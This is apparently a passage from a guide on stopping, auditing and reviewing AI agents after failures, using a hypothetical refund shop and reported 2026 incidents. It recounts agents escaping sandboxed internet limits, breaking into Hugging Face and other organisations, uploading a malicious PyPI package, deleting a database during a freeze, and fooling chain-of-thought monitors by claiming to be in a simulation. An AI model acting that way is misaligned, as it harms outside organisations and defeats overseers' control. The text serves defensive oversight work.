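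All copies of the agent also need to share one breaker. AWS recommends keeping the breaker's state where every agent can read it. Each of the shop's 2,000 copies makes five decisions an hour and gets one wrong about every four hours, so a separate breaker for each copy would never reach five failures in 30 seconds.

### Breakers in a test system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from systems that combine several AI components, such as a document search and a language model. They sorted the incidents into 23 types of failure, then deliberately caused each type in their own six-component system, running it 100 times with and without each safeguard. Their circuit breaker opened after five failures in 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds. It cut the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4.

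Breakers can therefore keep a failure from spreading through a system, but Paul and Nandy measured this by counting components rather than wrong actions. They also tested only one system, outside live use, with faults they had designed themselves. A company with a different system could get very different results.

Counting errors is not enough, because in 51% of the incidents they reported, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job changed how the search system encoded documents but not how it encoded questions. The search kept returning documents, many of them irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

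Paul and Nandy conclude that a breaker for AI has to monitor output quality. In their tests, quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures and added about 0.12 seconds to a typical request. A similar check at the shop could compare each refund decision with the policy, but it would approve wrong decisions if it used the faulty document.

### Loops of successful calls

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studies 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one, an agent meant to verify other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so a limit on errors could not have stopped it, and the loop ended only when a person killed the run.

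The platform now uses breakers that look for a lack of progress, at five levels:

| Level | What trips the breaker |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | Four identical calls |
| Session | Four turns that neither find anything new nor change anything |
| One failure | The same failure returns too many times |
| One component | Repairs stop making progress, though the agent may first get one more round with a stronger model |
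| Whole run | The run reaches its overall limit |

The first breaker would have stopped the original loop in under a minute. The session breaker compares file contents rather than names, so rereading a file counts as progress if the file has changed.

Progress can be hard to measure, though. An earlier breaker on the same platform identified each failure by the name of the test that failed. That name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the breaker tripped on the third round of every repair it monitored. In one run, it stopped the repair of a component that had gone from crashing to failing five tests and then two. That run had reached six working components out of six and ended with three.

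Shaikh and colleagues recorded 12 incidents in which the platform's own controls blocked correct work. In the worst, an agent spent 107 turns unable to save any changes because a control had wrongly barred it from the file containing the defect. The platform now tests 13 of its controls against examples of correct work each time it starts, and will not run if any control rejects one.

The study calls loops without progress the dominant failure but gives no breakdown of the 147 incidents by type. It covers a single platform, and the team that built the platform also diagnosed the incidents. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the new breakers help.

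Other evidence suggests that endless loops are a real but perhaps uncommon defect. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them (0.7%), though their scanner can find only loops that are visible in the code. Toolkits for building agents usually offer a limit on repeated steps, but some programmers leave it out or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, attributed about 22% of the failures in developers' online discussions to tasks that didn't end properly. They also found that loops are harder to interrupt from outside when many run at once.

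A simple version of the progress breaker needs little code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests stopping an agent when its last three outputs are identical, alongside fixed limits on steps, time and money. This would catch a refund agent stuck on one order. To catch failures caused by the faulty document, the shop needs a second breaker connected to the CUSUM alarm on its checked decisions.

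### What to stop

A breaker can stop one type of action, one customer's requests, one version of the model or every agent. Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for several independent services, because errors from one can block requests to another that is working.

Suppose the mistake in the policy document concerns only electronics, which make up 10% of requests. Stopping refund decisions on electronics would remove almost all the extra errors and hold up 1,000 requests an hour, compared with 10,000 for stopping all refund decisions.

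The shop doesn't know at first that the problem is limited to electronics, but it can find out quickly. If the first three errors that checkers find all involve electronics, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result once in 1,000 times. With this fault, that result would occur about 75% of the time.

Until it has such evidence, the shop should stop everything that shares the suspected cause, then release the parts it finds to be sound. Guessing which parts are faulty can do damage. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, an automatic rule once flagged five components as faulty when only two were. Agents then tried to repair all five and broke the three that had been working.

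A circuit breaker can also block only some types of action. The shop could block payments while letting the agent keep looking up orders and drafting replies for later. But if the agents might be passing bad information to one another, it would be safer to stop them all.

### How much evidence to wait for

A false stop delays correct work, and a late stop allows more wrong actions. If p is the probability that the fault is real, F is the cost of a false stop and L is the cost of waiting when the fault is real, stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F. That gives:

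**stop when p > F / (F + L)**

Suppose a false stop lasts 30 minutes and delays 5,000 requests. If each delay costs the shop 10 cents and the investigation costs $100, F is $600. If the agent is faulty and the shop waits another hour for better evidence, the agent makes 450 more wrong decisions at $20 each, so L is $9,000. The shop should stop the agent once the probability of a fault exceeds 600 / 9,600, or about 6%.

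To estimate that probability, the shop can combine its past experience with the latest sample. Suppose a fault this large is normally present in one hour in 1,000. If checkers find three errors in an hourly sample of 100 decisions, the probability of a fault rises from 0.1% to about 1%. With four errors it rises to about 10%, which is enough to stop. If someone has just uploaded a new document and one upload in 20 causes such a fault, three errors raise the probability to 37%. The breaker should therefore be more sensitive after a change.

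The same costs help in choosing between the two CUSUM thresholds. The more sensitive alarm produces about 17 false stops a year, costing about $10,000. For a fault as large as the faulty document, it prevents about 260 wrong decisions, saving $5,200, so two such faults a year would be enough for it to pay for itself. For a fault that only doubles the error rate, it prevents almost 25,000 wrong decisions, saving about $500,000. Complaints would probably reveal that fault before the less sensitive alarm did, which reduces the saving, but one such fault every 20 years could still justify the more sensitive alarm.

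These prices are all assumptions, and $20 may be far too low for a customer who needs the money for rent. The formula also assumes the shop can make up for any harm with money, which is harder to defend when an agent can delete records or expose private data.

### Where the requests go

If blocked requests go to the shop's review team, which reads six files an hour, the team falls behind almost immediately because 10,000 requests arrive every hour. The table shows how many requests build up during a stop and how long each way of clearing them would take. It assumes that the agent can handle 12,000 requests an hour once it restarts, which is 2,000 more than arrive.

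| Length of stop | Requests waiting | Time for the team to read them | Time for the restarted agent to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2,500 | 52 working days | 1¼ hours |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 208 working days | 5 hours |
| 8 hours | 80,000 | Over 6 years | 40 hours |

Hiring more people would not solve this, since even a hundred such teams could read only 6% of incoming requests. Reserving the team for emergencies might not work either, because if one request in 1,000 is urgent, ten urgent requests arrive each hour and the team can read only about six.

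AWS suggests fallbacks in which the agent tries another tool, then offers a reduced service, and only then hands the task to a person. If a model fails, a different model can take over, but it would read the same faulty document. Software with fixed rules could pay the clearest claims, such as those for unopened goods returned within a week. Even if it settled 90% of requests, the remaining 1,000 an hour would be 167 times what the team can read.

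Most requests will therefore have to wait for the agent. Microsoft describes a breaker that records blocked requests in a journal and sends them again later. The shop should save what each customer asked for rather than what the agent decided, so the agent can apply the corrected policy. It should also tell customers that their requests are waiting, following AWS's advice to notify users when service quality drops.

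### Tasks that are half finished

If each refund request takes 36 seconds, the agent is working on about 100 of them at any moment. When the shop stops the agent, some customers will have received only the payment and others only the confirmation.

Stopping may also take effect later than it seems to. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six widely used toolkits for building agents. Khan expected them to meet four conditions:

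1. While a task waits for approval, none of its restricted actions takes effect.
2. An action that a person rejects never happens.
3. When a task resumes, it doesn't repeat an action it has already completed.
4. After the software reports that a task has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

None of the six toolkits met all four. Five could pause for approval before an action, but the pause did not hold back another action running in parallel. In all six, at least some actions already begun could take effect after the toolkit reported the task as cancelled. Two versions of one toolkit repeated completed steps when a task resumed.

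Whether an action gets through during a pause depends on how the agent orders its work. In live tests with tasks written to allow the problem, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, and the problem remained possible but did not occur.

Khan fixed the failures by adding a gate outside the toolkit and requiring every action to pass through it. The gate blocked all the violations found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it. At the shop, the payment system could serve as the gate for refunds, but the email system would need its own, or the agent could keep sending refusals.

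The gate's record would also show how far each of the 100 unfinished tasks had got. The shop could then pause each task after its last completed action and decide later whether to continue or reverse it.

### Who may use the kill switch

A kill switch lets a person stop a set of agents at once, but having one doesn't ensure a quick stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection took less than a tenth of the time between the first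 successful question and the end of the run.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set its target of pausing activity if staff couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If this alert counted as serious, the run continued about two hours too long. In June, on-call staff wrongly judged that a test didn't need to be stopped and let it continue, whereas in September the automatic stop didn't work.

At the shop, whoever is on call should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. If reaching a manager takes 40 minutes, a real fault would cause 300 extra wrong decisions in that time, costing $6,000, or ten times as much as a false stop. The shop would also have to accept some false stops without blaming whoever stopped the agent, or staff would seek approval anyway.

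Giving the switch to more people raises the risk that someone will press it by mistake or out of malice, or that an attacker who obtains a password will shut down the shop's refunds. One compromise is to let customer service staff stop a single customer's requests or one type of refund, and let only on-call staff stop every agent. The system should record who stopped what and why. The shop can require a second person for a restart, because a wrong restart can do more harm than a short delay.

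The switch also has to stop the agent's actions, including those already under way. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a commercial kill switch in November that cuts agents off from their models. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the company was still developing controls for other layers, including cloud systems, user identities and apps. An agent without its model can't choose a new action, but a payment it has already requested may still go through.

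An instruction to stop is weaker still. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction, but nothing in the software enforced it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which recounts the case, also reports an unenforced limit in its own software, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. It proposes asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces a control. If none would, the tests don't show that the control works. The shop could test its kill switch by pressing it in a practice system and checking that no payment or email goes out. AWS recommends practising recovery from failures every quarter.

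### Tests before restarting

An ordinary breaker closes after a few successful trials, which is too little evidence for an agent. Even if staff check each trial properly, an agent with a 5% error rate will get 20 decisions in a row right about 36% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the shop needs 59 correct decisions in a row, which take the team about ten hours to read. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct decisions in a row and 50 hours.

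The shop can learn more from requests whose correct answers it already knows. It can first rerun those the agent got wrong to check that the corrected document fixes them. Restoring the faulty document in a test system should bring the errors back, which is how Shaikh and colleagues confirmed many of their diagnoses. The shop should also rerun past refunds that staff decided correctly, to see whether the correction has caused new errors. Software can compare the answers within minutes because nobody has to read the files again.

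Fixing the known errors may not be enough, as OpenAI found when its agents got back online soon after the July repairs. Before restarting, someone at the shop should be able to explain why the error affected some customers and not others. If the explanation covers only electronics but a third of the errors involve shoes, there is probably a second fault.

Staff should also account for the half-finished tasks and repair any stop control that failed. The agent can then restart on 1% of new requests, with its breaker set to the more sensitive threshold. The shop should also release the 80,000 waiting requests gradually, because a fault that the tests missed could affect a very large number of them if the agent processed them at full speed.

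## Finding every affected action

Stopping the refund agent prevents new errors, but the shop still has to find the roughly 4,000 wrong decisions among the 80,000 that the agent made in eight hours. Complaints will reveal only some of them, and the review team can't read every file, so the shop has to search its logs.

### What the log has to contain

A search can use only what the software recorded at the time. The shop needs five kinds of record for each invocation:

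| Record | What the shop can find with it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the run, and of any run that started it | Every action that belongs to one task, including those of helper agents |
| Versions of the model, prompt, policy document and tools | Every run that used the faulty version |
| Inputs, such as the customer's message and order | The requests to which the mistake applies |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent saw when it decided |
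| Effects, as confirmed by the payment or email system | What happened to the customer |

Shops need to save the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves, even though the results take up more space. A courier's tracking page that showed "delivered to depot" on Monday may show "delivered" by Friday. If the log records only that the agent opened the page, nobody can tell later why it refused the refund.

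Reviewers should take the record of completed actions from the system that carried them out. Khan tested agent toolkits and found that an action can still take effect after the toolkit reports the task as cancelled, so the agent's log may not accurately show which payments went out.

Investigators can reconstruct even a long and messy episode from detailed logs. Those investigating the attack on Hugging Face used logs to piece together more than 17,000 events, according to an Axios report relayed by SiliconANGLE.

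The shop also has to decide how long to keep its logs. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident that had happened in January, and in late September OpenAI found one from June. Neither company could have found them if it had deleted its logs after 90 days. But customers' messages contain personal details that the shop shouldn't keep forever. It could delete the messages after a year and keep the versions, run identities and effects for longer. Once the messages were deleted, it could still list who was exposed to an old fault, but it couldn't rerun their requests.

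### From the cause to the people harmed

Once staff have traced the errors to the policy document, they can work outward from it:

1. List every run that used the faulty version. These 80,000 runs are the exposed ones.
2. Narrow the list to requests the mistake could affect. If it concerns only electronics, 8,000 remain.
3. Rerun those requests in a test system with the corrected document and the saved inputs, and list the decisions that change.
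4. Check the payment and email records to see which of the original decisions took effect.
5. Look for later decisions that relied on the wrong ones.

Of the 8,000 electronics decisions, about 3,640 are wrong, 3,600 because of the document and 40 for ordinary reasons. If 0.5% of the reruns are also wrong, about 3,640 decisions will change. About 20 of those changes will be new mistakes, and about 20 wrong decisions will go undetected because the agent gets them wrong both times. The number of undetected errors could be somewhat higher, since a request that misleads one copy of a model tends to mislead others.

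The second step is risky because the mistake may have affected more requests than staff think. The restarted agent can handle 12,000 requests an hour, so the shop could skip that step and rerun all 80,000 in about seven hours. But people would then have to check about 720 more changed decisions, about half of them new mistakes.

The gap between exposure and harm can be much larger than this. In one test described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model that was supposed to attack a fictional company scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one.

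The fifth step can lead to people the agent never dealt with. In another test, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude didn't know existed, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A log of Claude's commands would show the upload, but identifying the 15 systems would require other evidence, such as download records or the data the systems sent back.

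At the shop, the equivalent would be a false fraud marker, which can mislead even agents that use the correct policy document. Staff would need to list every run that read one of these markers, then check whether those runs left further notes for other agents.

### Anthropic's two scans

Unlike the refund shop, which knows what caused its failures, Anthropic had to search without knowing whether it had a problem. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, it began looking for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The review covered 141,006 runs.

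The list of runs was incomplete. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found another set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

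Anthropic attributes the gap to the agentic search, but the scope of the review was also unreliable. The company had tried to review the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In all four incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access anyway. A review based on mistaken beliefs about a system's setup can miss affected runs. Network logs would have been better evidence because they record the connections a run makes, regardless of what anyone intended.

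For the next scan, Anthropic collected about 481 million transcripts, around 3,400 times as many as before. They included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and logs from helper agents. A first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

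The result is reassuring about large incidents, but less severe cases may exist. The scan covered many, but possibly not all, of the tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it would catch unknown ones. A scan that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the scan.

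Some incidents may also leave no transcript in the company's own logs. Besides the four incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. A shop that hires an outside firm to run some of its agents would also need that firm's logs.

The agent's reasoning may also persuade an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the fact. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A separate scan did find the PyPI incident. Still, any reviewer that reads an agent's explanations could make the same mistake as the monitors. The shop could reduce this risk by giving its AI reviewer the order, the policy and the final decision, without the agent's reasons.

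### OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes

OpenAI's search began with a known attack, the break-in at Hugging Face. Over the following weeks, according to OpenAI's technical report, investigators followed the agents' activity and identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. This is the easier kind of search because investigators can follow each known run to the next.

Searching for unrelated incidents is much more work. In an update on 30 September 2026, OpenAI said the records totalled about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. According to *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* (Zahn, 2026), a broad search picks out possible cases, three passes by AI reviewers narrow them down, and human investigators look at what remains. The review runs on about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and costs more than $500,000 a day.

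That works out at about $3 per chip per hour, so the figure probably covers computing but not the investigators' pay. A month at that rate costs about $15 million. The company expected to add more computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

OpenAI estimated that one person would need 66 million years to read 50 petabytes of plain English. That is a fair conversion of the file size but a poor guide to how many runs the company has to check, which depends on the average size of a run. Fifty petabytes could hold 500 million runs averaging 100 megabytes each, about as many as in Anthropic's wider scan, or 500 billion runs averaging 100 kilobytes.

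OpenAI is working back through its records month by month, looking for cases in which models accessed and changed websites or took actions involving passwords and other credentials. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. It later broadened its review to include categories such as "agent spam", its term for agents posting on other people's websites. A search for break-ins could easily have missed thousands of posts on a wiki that anyone may edit.

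The Australian cases are another argument for a wide scope. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed several government websites in unauthorised ways. One of their tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. If OpenAI had searched only its cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic did at first, it would not have looked at a task like that.

A month into the review, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. It was still finding new cases on 29 September, when it discovered that agents had accessed unpublished historical data on bushfires through a New South Wales government website in June. *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (IANS, 2026) notes that OpenAI had said the review could take months, and *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million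 dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it was continuing on 5 October.

Outside researchers were searching too, and on 25 September they reported agent activity that had not been public before, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Bot Mutiny also reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unapproved edits to its wikis by agents it believes were OpenAI's. OpenAI may already have known about some of this activity.

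### The arithmetic of staged screening

Both companies began with an inexpensive, broad search and left human review for the end. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged, the review would take about 767,000 hours, or 383 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Reading all 481 million transcripts at the same rate would take about 20,000 person-years.

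Suppose instead that an AI reviewer reads the 9.2 million transcripts and passes one in 1,000 to people. At five minutes each, those 9,200 transcripts would take 767 hours to read, or about a month for five people. Even this may be optimistic, because some transcripts are far too long to judge in five minutes. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model.

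Most of the transcripts people read will also be harmless. If only seven of the 9,200 are serious, a reader goes through about 1,300 harmless ones for each serious one, and may well be skimming by the time they reach it.

Each stage can also lose real cases. The share of truly affected cases that a search finds is its recall. When a case has to get through every stage, the recall of the whole search is:

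**overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 × … × recall of the last stage**

Each stage's recall counts only the affected cases that reach it, so the overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls. OpenAI's process has five stages: the broad search, three AI passes and the human investigators. The company hasn't published the recall of any of them. If each were 95%, the overall recall would be 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the process would miss 23 of every 100 affected cases. At 90% each, it would miss 41. To find 95% of cases overall, each stage would need a recall of about 99%.

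A company that measures each stage separately, on the same full set of test cases, can't multiply the results to get the overall detection rate. If five stages each catch 95% of the cases, the search finds 95% when they all miss the same cases, but only 75% when each misses different ones. Correlated errors do a lot of damage when agents act, but they help here because a case missed at one stage would probably have been missed at the next anyway.

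The stages can also work in parallel. Suppose three AI reviewers read the same transcripts and the company keeps any transcript that at least one of them flags. If each reviewer independently misses 5% of cases, all three will miss the same case about once in 8,000. But they would also produce up to three times as many false alarms. And if the reviewers were three copies of one model, they would miss many of the same cases.

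Relevant transcripts lost at the first stage are the hardest to notice, because later stages don't review what it discards. In Anthropic's wider scan, the first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts. These might include cases where an agent did damage inside the company's own network and no public address appeared in the transcript. The filter suited Anthropic's search for internet access, but it would be a poor way to look for deleted files.

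### What a clean random sample can prove

Reviewers can check the discarded transcripts by reading a random sample of them. If the sample contains an affected case, the filter has a gap. If it doesn't, the rate of affected cases among the discarded transcripts is probably low, but how low a rate reviewers can infer depends on the size of the sample.

Suppose a share p of the transcripts is affected. The chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n checks without a hit, the shop or company can therefore be 95% confident that:

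**share affected < 3 / n**

If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, they could be 95% confident, by the statistical rule of three, that fewer than one in 1,000 was affected. But one in 1,000 would still be about 470,000 transcripts.

This is an upper limit, not an estimate. Transcripts with no sign of internet access are very unlikely to contain hundreds of thousands of attacks on outside systems, but the sample can't rule that out, so confidence that they don't has to come from knowing how the filter works. To bring the limit down to 1,000 by sampling alone, people would have to read about 1.4 million transcripts and find no attacks, which would take 59 person-years at five minutes per transcript.

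Sampling works much better in a small group. If reviewers checked a sample of 3,000 from 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found no affected ones, the upper limit on affected runs in the group would be about 141. It therefore makes sense to divide the discarded records by risk and do most of the checks where an agent had powerful tools or a reason to misuse them.

The rule also holds only if the checker recognises every affected case in the sample. If checkers notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 / n. The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole period under review, because even 3,000 transcripts from last week can't be used to estimate how often the failure happened in January.

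The shop could use the rule to test its belief that only electronics were affected. Its team would need 50 hours to read 300 of the other 72,000 decisions. They would probably find one or two wrong decisions, because the agent always makes some mistakes, and would have to check whether the faulty document had caused them. If it had caused none, up to 720 of the 72,000 decisions could still be affected. Rerunning all 72,000 would give the shop more evidence, but the team would have more changes to check.

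### Planted cases and independent searches

Planted cases measure recall directly. Before a search begins, someone adds transcripts with known problems to the pile without telling the reviewers which they are, then counts how many the search finds. If it finds 285 out of 300, its recall for cases like those is about 95%. If it finds all 300, its recall for such cases is probably above 99%, by the rule of three.

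For very rare problems, planting known cases works better than random sampling. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, so a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none of them. Planted cases also show which stage of the search misses them. If the AI reviewers receive 290 of the 300 planted cases and pass on only 200, the shop knows to fix the review stage before it repeats the search.

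This method is limited because people can plant only the problems they have thought of. In July, a team at OpenAI might have planted break-ins and stolen passwords, but probably not an agent leaving messages on a German wiki. Made-up cases may also be more obvious than real ones, which would make recall look higher than it is. Real incidents with the names and details changed would be a better test, and some should include an agent insisting that everything is a simulation.

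Comparing two independent searches doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the problems look like. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same calculation works for affected cases:

**estimated total = cases found by A × cases found by B / cases found by both**

Suppose the faulty document caused 1,800 wrong refusals. The shop doesn't know this number, but its log search finds 1,620 of them. Separately, 200 customers complain about refusals that turn out to have the same cause, and 180 of these are already on the shop's list. The log search therefore found 90% of the refusals that customers reported. If it also found 90% of the unreported ones, the total is 1,620 / 0.9, or 1,800, and about 160 affected customers are neither on the list nor among those who complained.

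The estimate is too low when the same cases are hidden from both searches. Suppose a fault kept another 300 refusals out of the log and also stopped the emails that would have told the customers. The log search would miss these refusals, and the customers wouldn't complain because they wouldn't know they had been refused. The estimate would leave out all 300, however closely the two lists agreed. The estimate is also no help with wrong payments, because customers rarely report them.

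AI companies would face this problem if they compared their findings with reports from the organisations their agents attacked. Those organisations are most likely to notice an outage or a flood of posts, which the company's own search would probably find too. Quiet intrusions may be missing from both the findings and the reports. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in its July report, and the two it reached had not detected the activity.

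Very small numbers make the comparison almost useless. Anthropic's July scan found three incidents, and its wider scan found four, including the same three. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3, or four, but one more incident would have changed that answer considerably. The two searches also were not independent, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider scan.

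METR's investigation could provide a more independent check. Its agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets it examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. For the investigation to serve as a second search, METR would have to choose some of the transcripts itself and search them before seeing Anthropic's list. If it studied only the four known incidents, it could learn a lot about their causes and still know almost nothing about how many others there were.

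## Organising human review by shared cause

When the refund shop reran its electronics requests with the corrected policy document, about 3,640 decisions changed. Reading them all at six files an hour would take the review team 607 hours, or 76 working days. Most of that reading would be repetitive, because one mistake explains 3,600 of the changes.

Suppose the faulty document swapped two return periods. Customers should have 30 days to return unopened electronics and 7 days to return opened ones, but the document had these the other way round. For returns made 8 to 30 days after delivery, the agent refused 1,800 customers with unopened goods and paid 1,800 with opened goods. The shop can settle nearly all of these cases in five steps:

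1. Group the suspected errors by likely cause.
2. Read a few cases from each group closely, including the order and the customer's message.
3. Write a rule that states which cases it covers, what the right decision is and which exceptions go to a person.
4. Have software apply the rule to the whole group.
5. Read a random sample of the results and correct the rule if necessary.

The rule for the refusals might be that the shop owes a refund if the goods were unopened, the customer asked 8 to 30 days after delivery, and the agent refused because the return was late. The file would go to a person if the order has a fraud marker or the customer also reported damage.

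The team could read 20 cases from each group, the 40 or so changes that fit neither group, and 100 results from each rule. That comes to 280 files, or about 47 hours, plus the exceptions.

If reviewers find mistakes in 3 of the 100 results for refusals, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%, or about 11 to 153 of the 1,800 customers. If all three customers had returned a bundle with only one item opened, the shop could add bundles to the exceptions, apply the rule again and draw a new sample. The shop can't use the old sample to test the new rule, because it wrote the exception to fit those files.

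### Grouping by fingerprint

A fingerprint is a short label that software builds from fixed details of an error. Errors with the same label go into the same group. Windows Error Reporting, which collects crash reports from about a billion computers, has grouped reports this way since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, Microsoft's account of the service's first ten years, explains that once Windows and Office ran on tens of millions of machines, programmers could no longer sort reports one by one.

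When a program crashes, the computer makes a label from the program's name, the component that failed and the position in the code where it stopped. Microsoft calls a group of reports with the same label a "bucket". Most reports contain little more than the label, which adds one to the bucket's count. If programmers need more detail, Microsoft's service requests a snapshot of memory from computers that report the same crash. Software on Microsoft's servers then regroups the reports by likely cause, using more than 500 rules of thumb. Some of these rules stop the software from attributing crashes to basic functions, such as the one that copies memory, which are never the real cause.

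Programmers start with the largest buckets. In an early trial of Office 2010, the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of error reports. But a high count doesn't always mean that many users are affected. During a malware outbreak in 2007, a single computer sent 27,000 reports. The refund shop should rank its groups by how many customers each one affects and how badly, not by the number of log entries.

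Large groups also help programmers find causes and test theories about them. In one set of crashes, 96% of the computers were running the same device driver, far above its normal share, and the driver's maker then found a bug in it. Another programmer tested a theory about a different fault on 10,000 memory snapshots. The shop could make a similar comparison by rerunning all 80,000 requests. About 83% of the changed decisions would involve electronics, which make up only 10% of requests.

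A wrong refund can't be traced to a place in the code, so the shop has to build its label from the log. The label could combine the policy version, the rule the agent applied and how the decision changed, as in "policy 12, electronics return period, refusal to payment".

### Grouping by similar text

Fingerprints only match when details repeat exactly, but two agents can make the same mistake in different words. Newer tools therefore convert each passage of a run's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and group passages with similar embeddings. *AgentCompass* (2025) does this with descriptions of agents' errors, using a grouping method that handles outliers.

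*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups millions of individual steps from agents' runs. A coding agent then reads steps from the centre of each group and from its edge, where unrelated steps are most likely to appear. It splits mixed groups and merges those that cover the same behaviour. The system also uses fingerprints where agents produce standard text, such as error messages. Dar warns that long passages are hard to group and that groups based on old runs may not suit new behaviour.

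Failures with similar transcripts don't always share a cause. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, give the example of an agent that fails to deliver a file. The agent may have stopped before saving the file or tried to save it and failed, and these problems need different fixes. In ProbeAgent, a model writes an explanation of each failure, and the system groups the explanations instead of the transcripts.

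ProbeAgent also tests the explanations by giving the same agent new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject or file format. If there are at least three such tasks and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the system attributes it to the agent's behaviour rather than to the original task.

Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent assigned to failures, but they also accepted 16.7% of similar alternatives, so close descriptions can be hard to tell apart. The system produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, or one for every 2.3 failures. Huang and colleagues were looking for variety, across 22 combinations of models and software. Grouping would save the shop little reading if its errors were that varied, but most of them come from one document.

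### Splitting one cause and merging several

Both methods can split one cause into many groups or merge different causes into one. Programmers at Microsoft call splitting "bucket spray" and merged groups "bucket bugs", according to the company's *Microspeak* (2020). Spray happens when a label includes something that varies from case to case, such as the time. A problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can then produce tens of thousands of groups of one, none of them large enough to attract attention. If the shop put the product code in its label, it might split the 1,800 wrong refusals into 600 groups of three, one for each product.

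Merging is more dangerous when the shop decides cases in batches, because everyone in the group gets the same answer. Suppose the shop groups refusals by the reason in the email, "return period has passed". The swapped periods caused some of these refusals, and a wrong delivery date on the courier's page caused others. If the shop reran the whole group with the corrected policy, the agent would again refuse the customers with wrong delivery dates, and their cases would look properly reviewed. Microsoft very rarely responded to buckets with several causes, because it was hard to write a reply that would help everyone in them.

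Microsoft's ten-year account estimates that splitting put up to 37% of reports from the Office 2010 trial in the wrong bucket, and that merging misplaced up to 14% of crashes in the core of Windows in 2008. These are different sets of crashes, so the figures don't show that splitting is generally more common.

A new label can also make an old fault look new, which Microsoft calls "failure shift". If the shop's label includes the policy version, each new version starts new groups. A fault that persists through the change will look like one problem that ended and another that just began.

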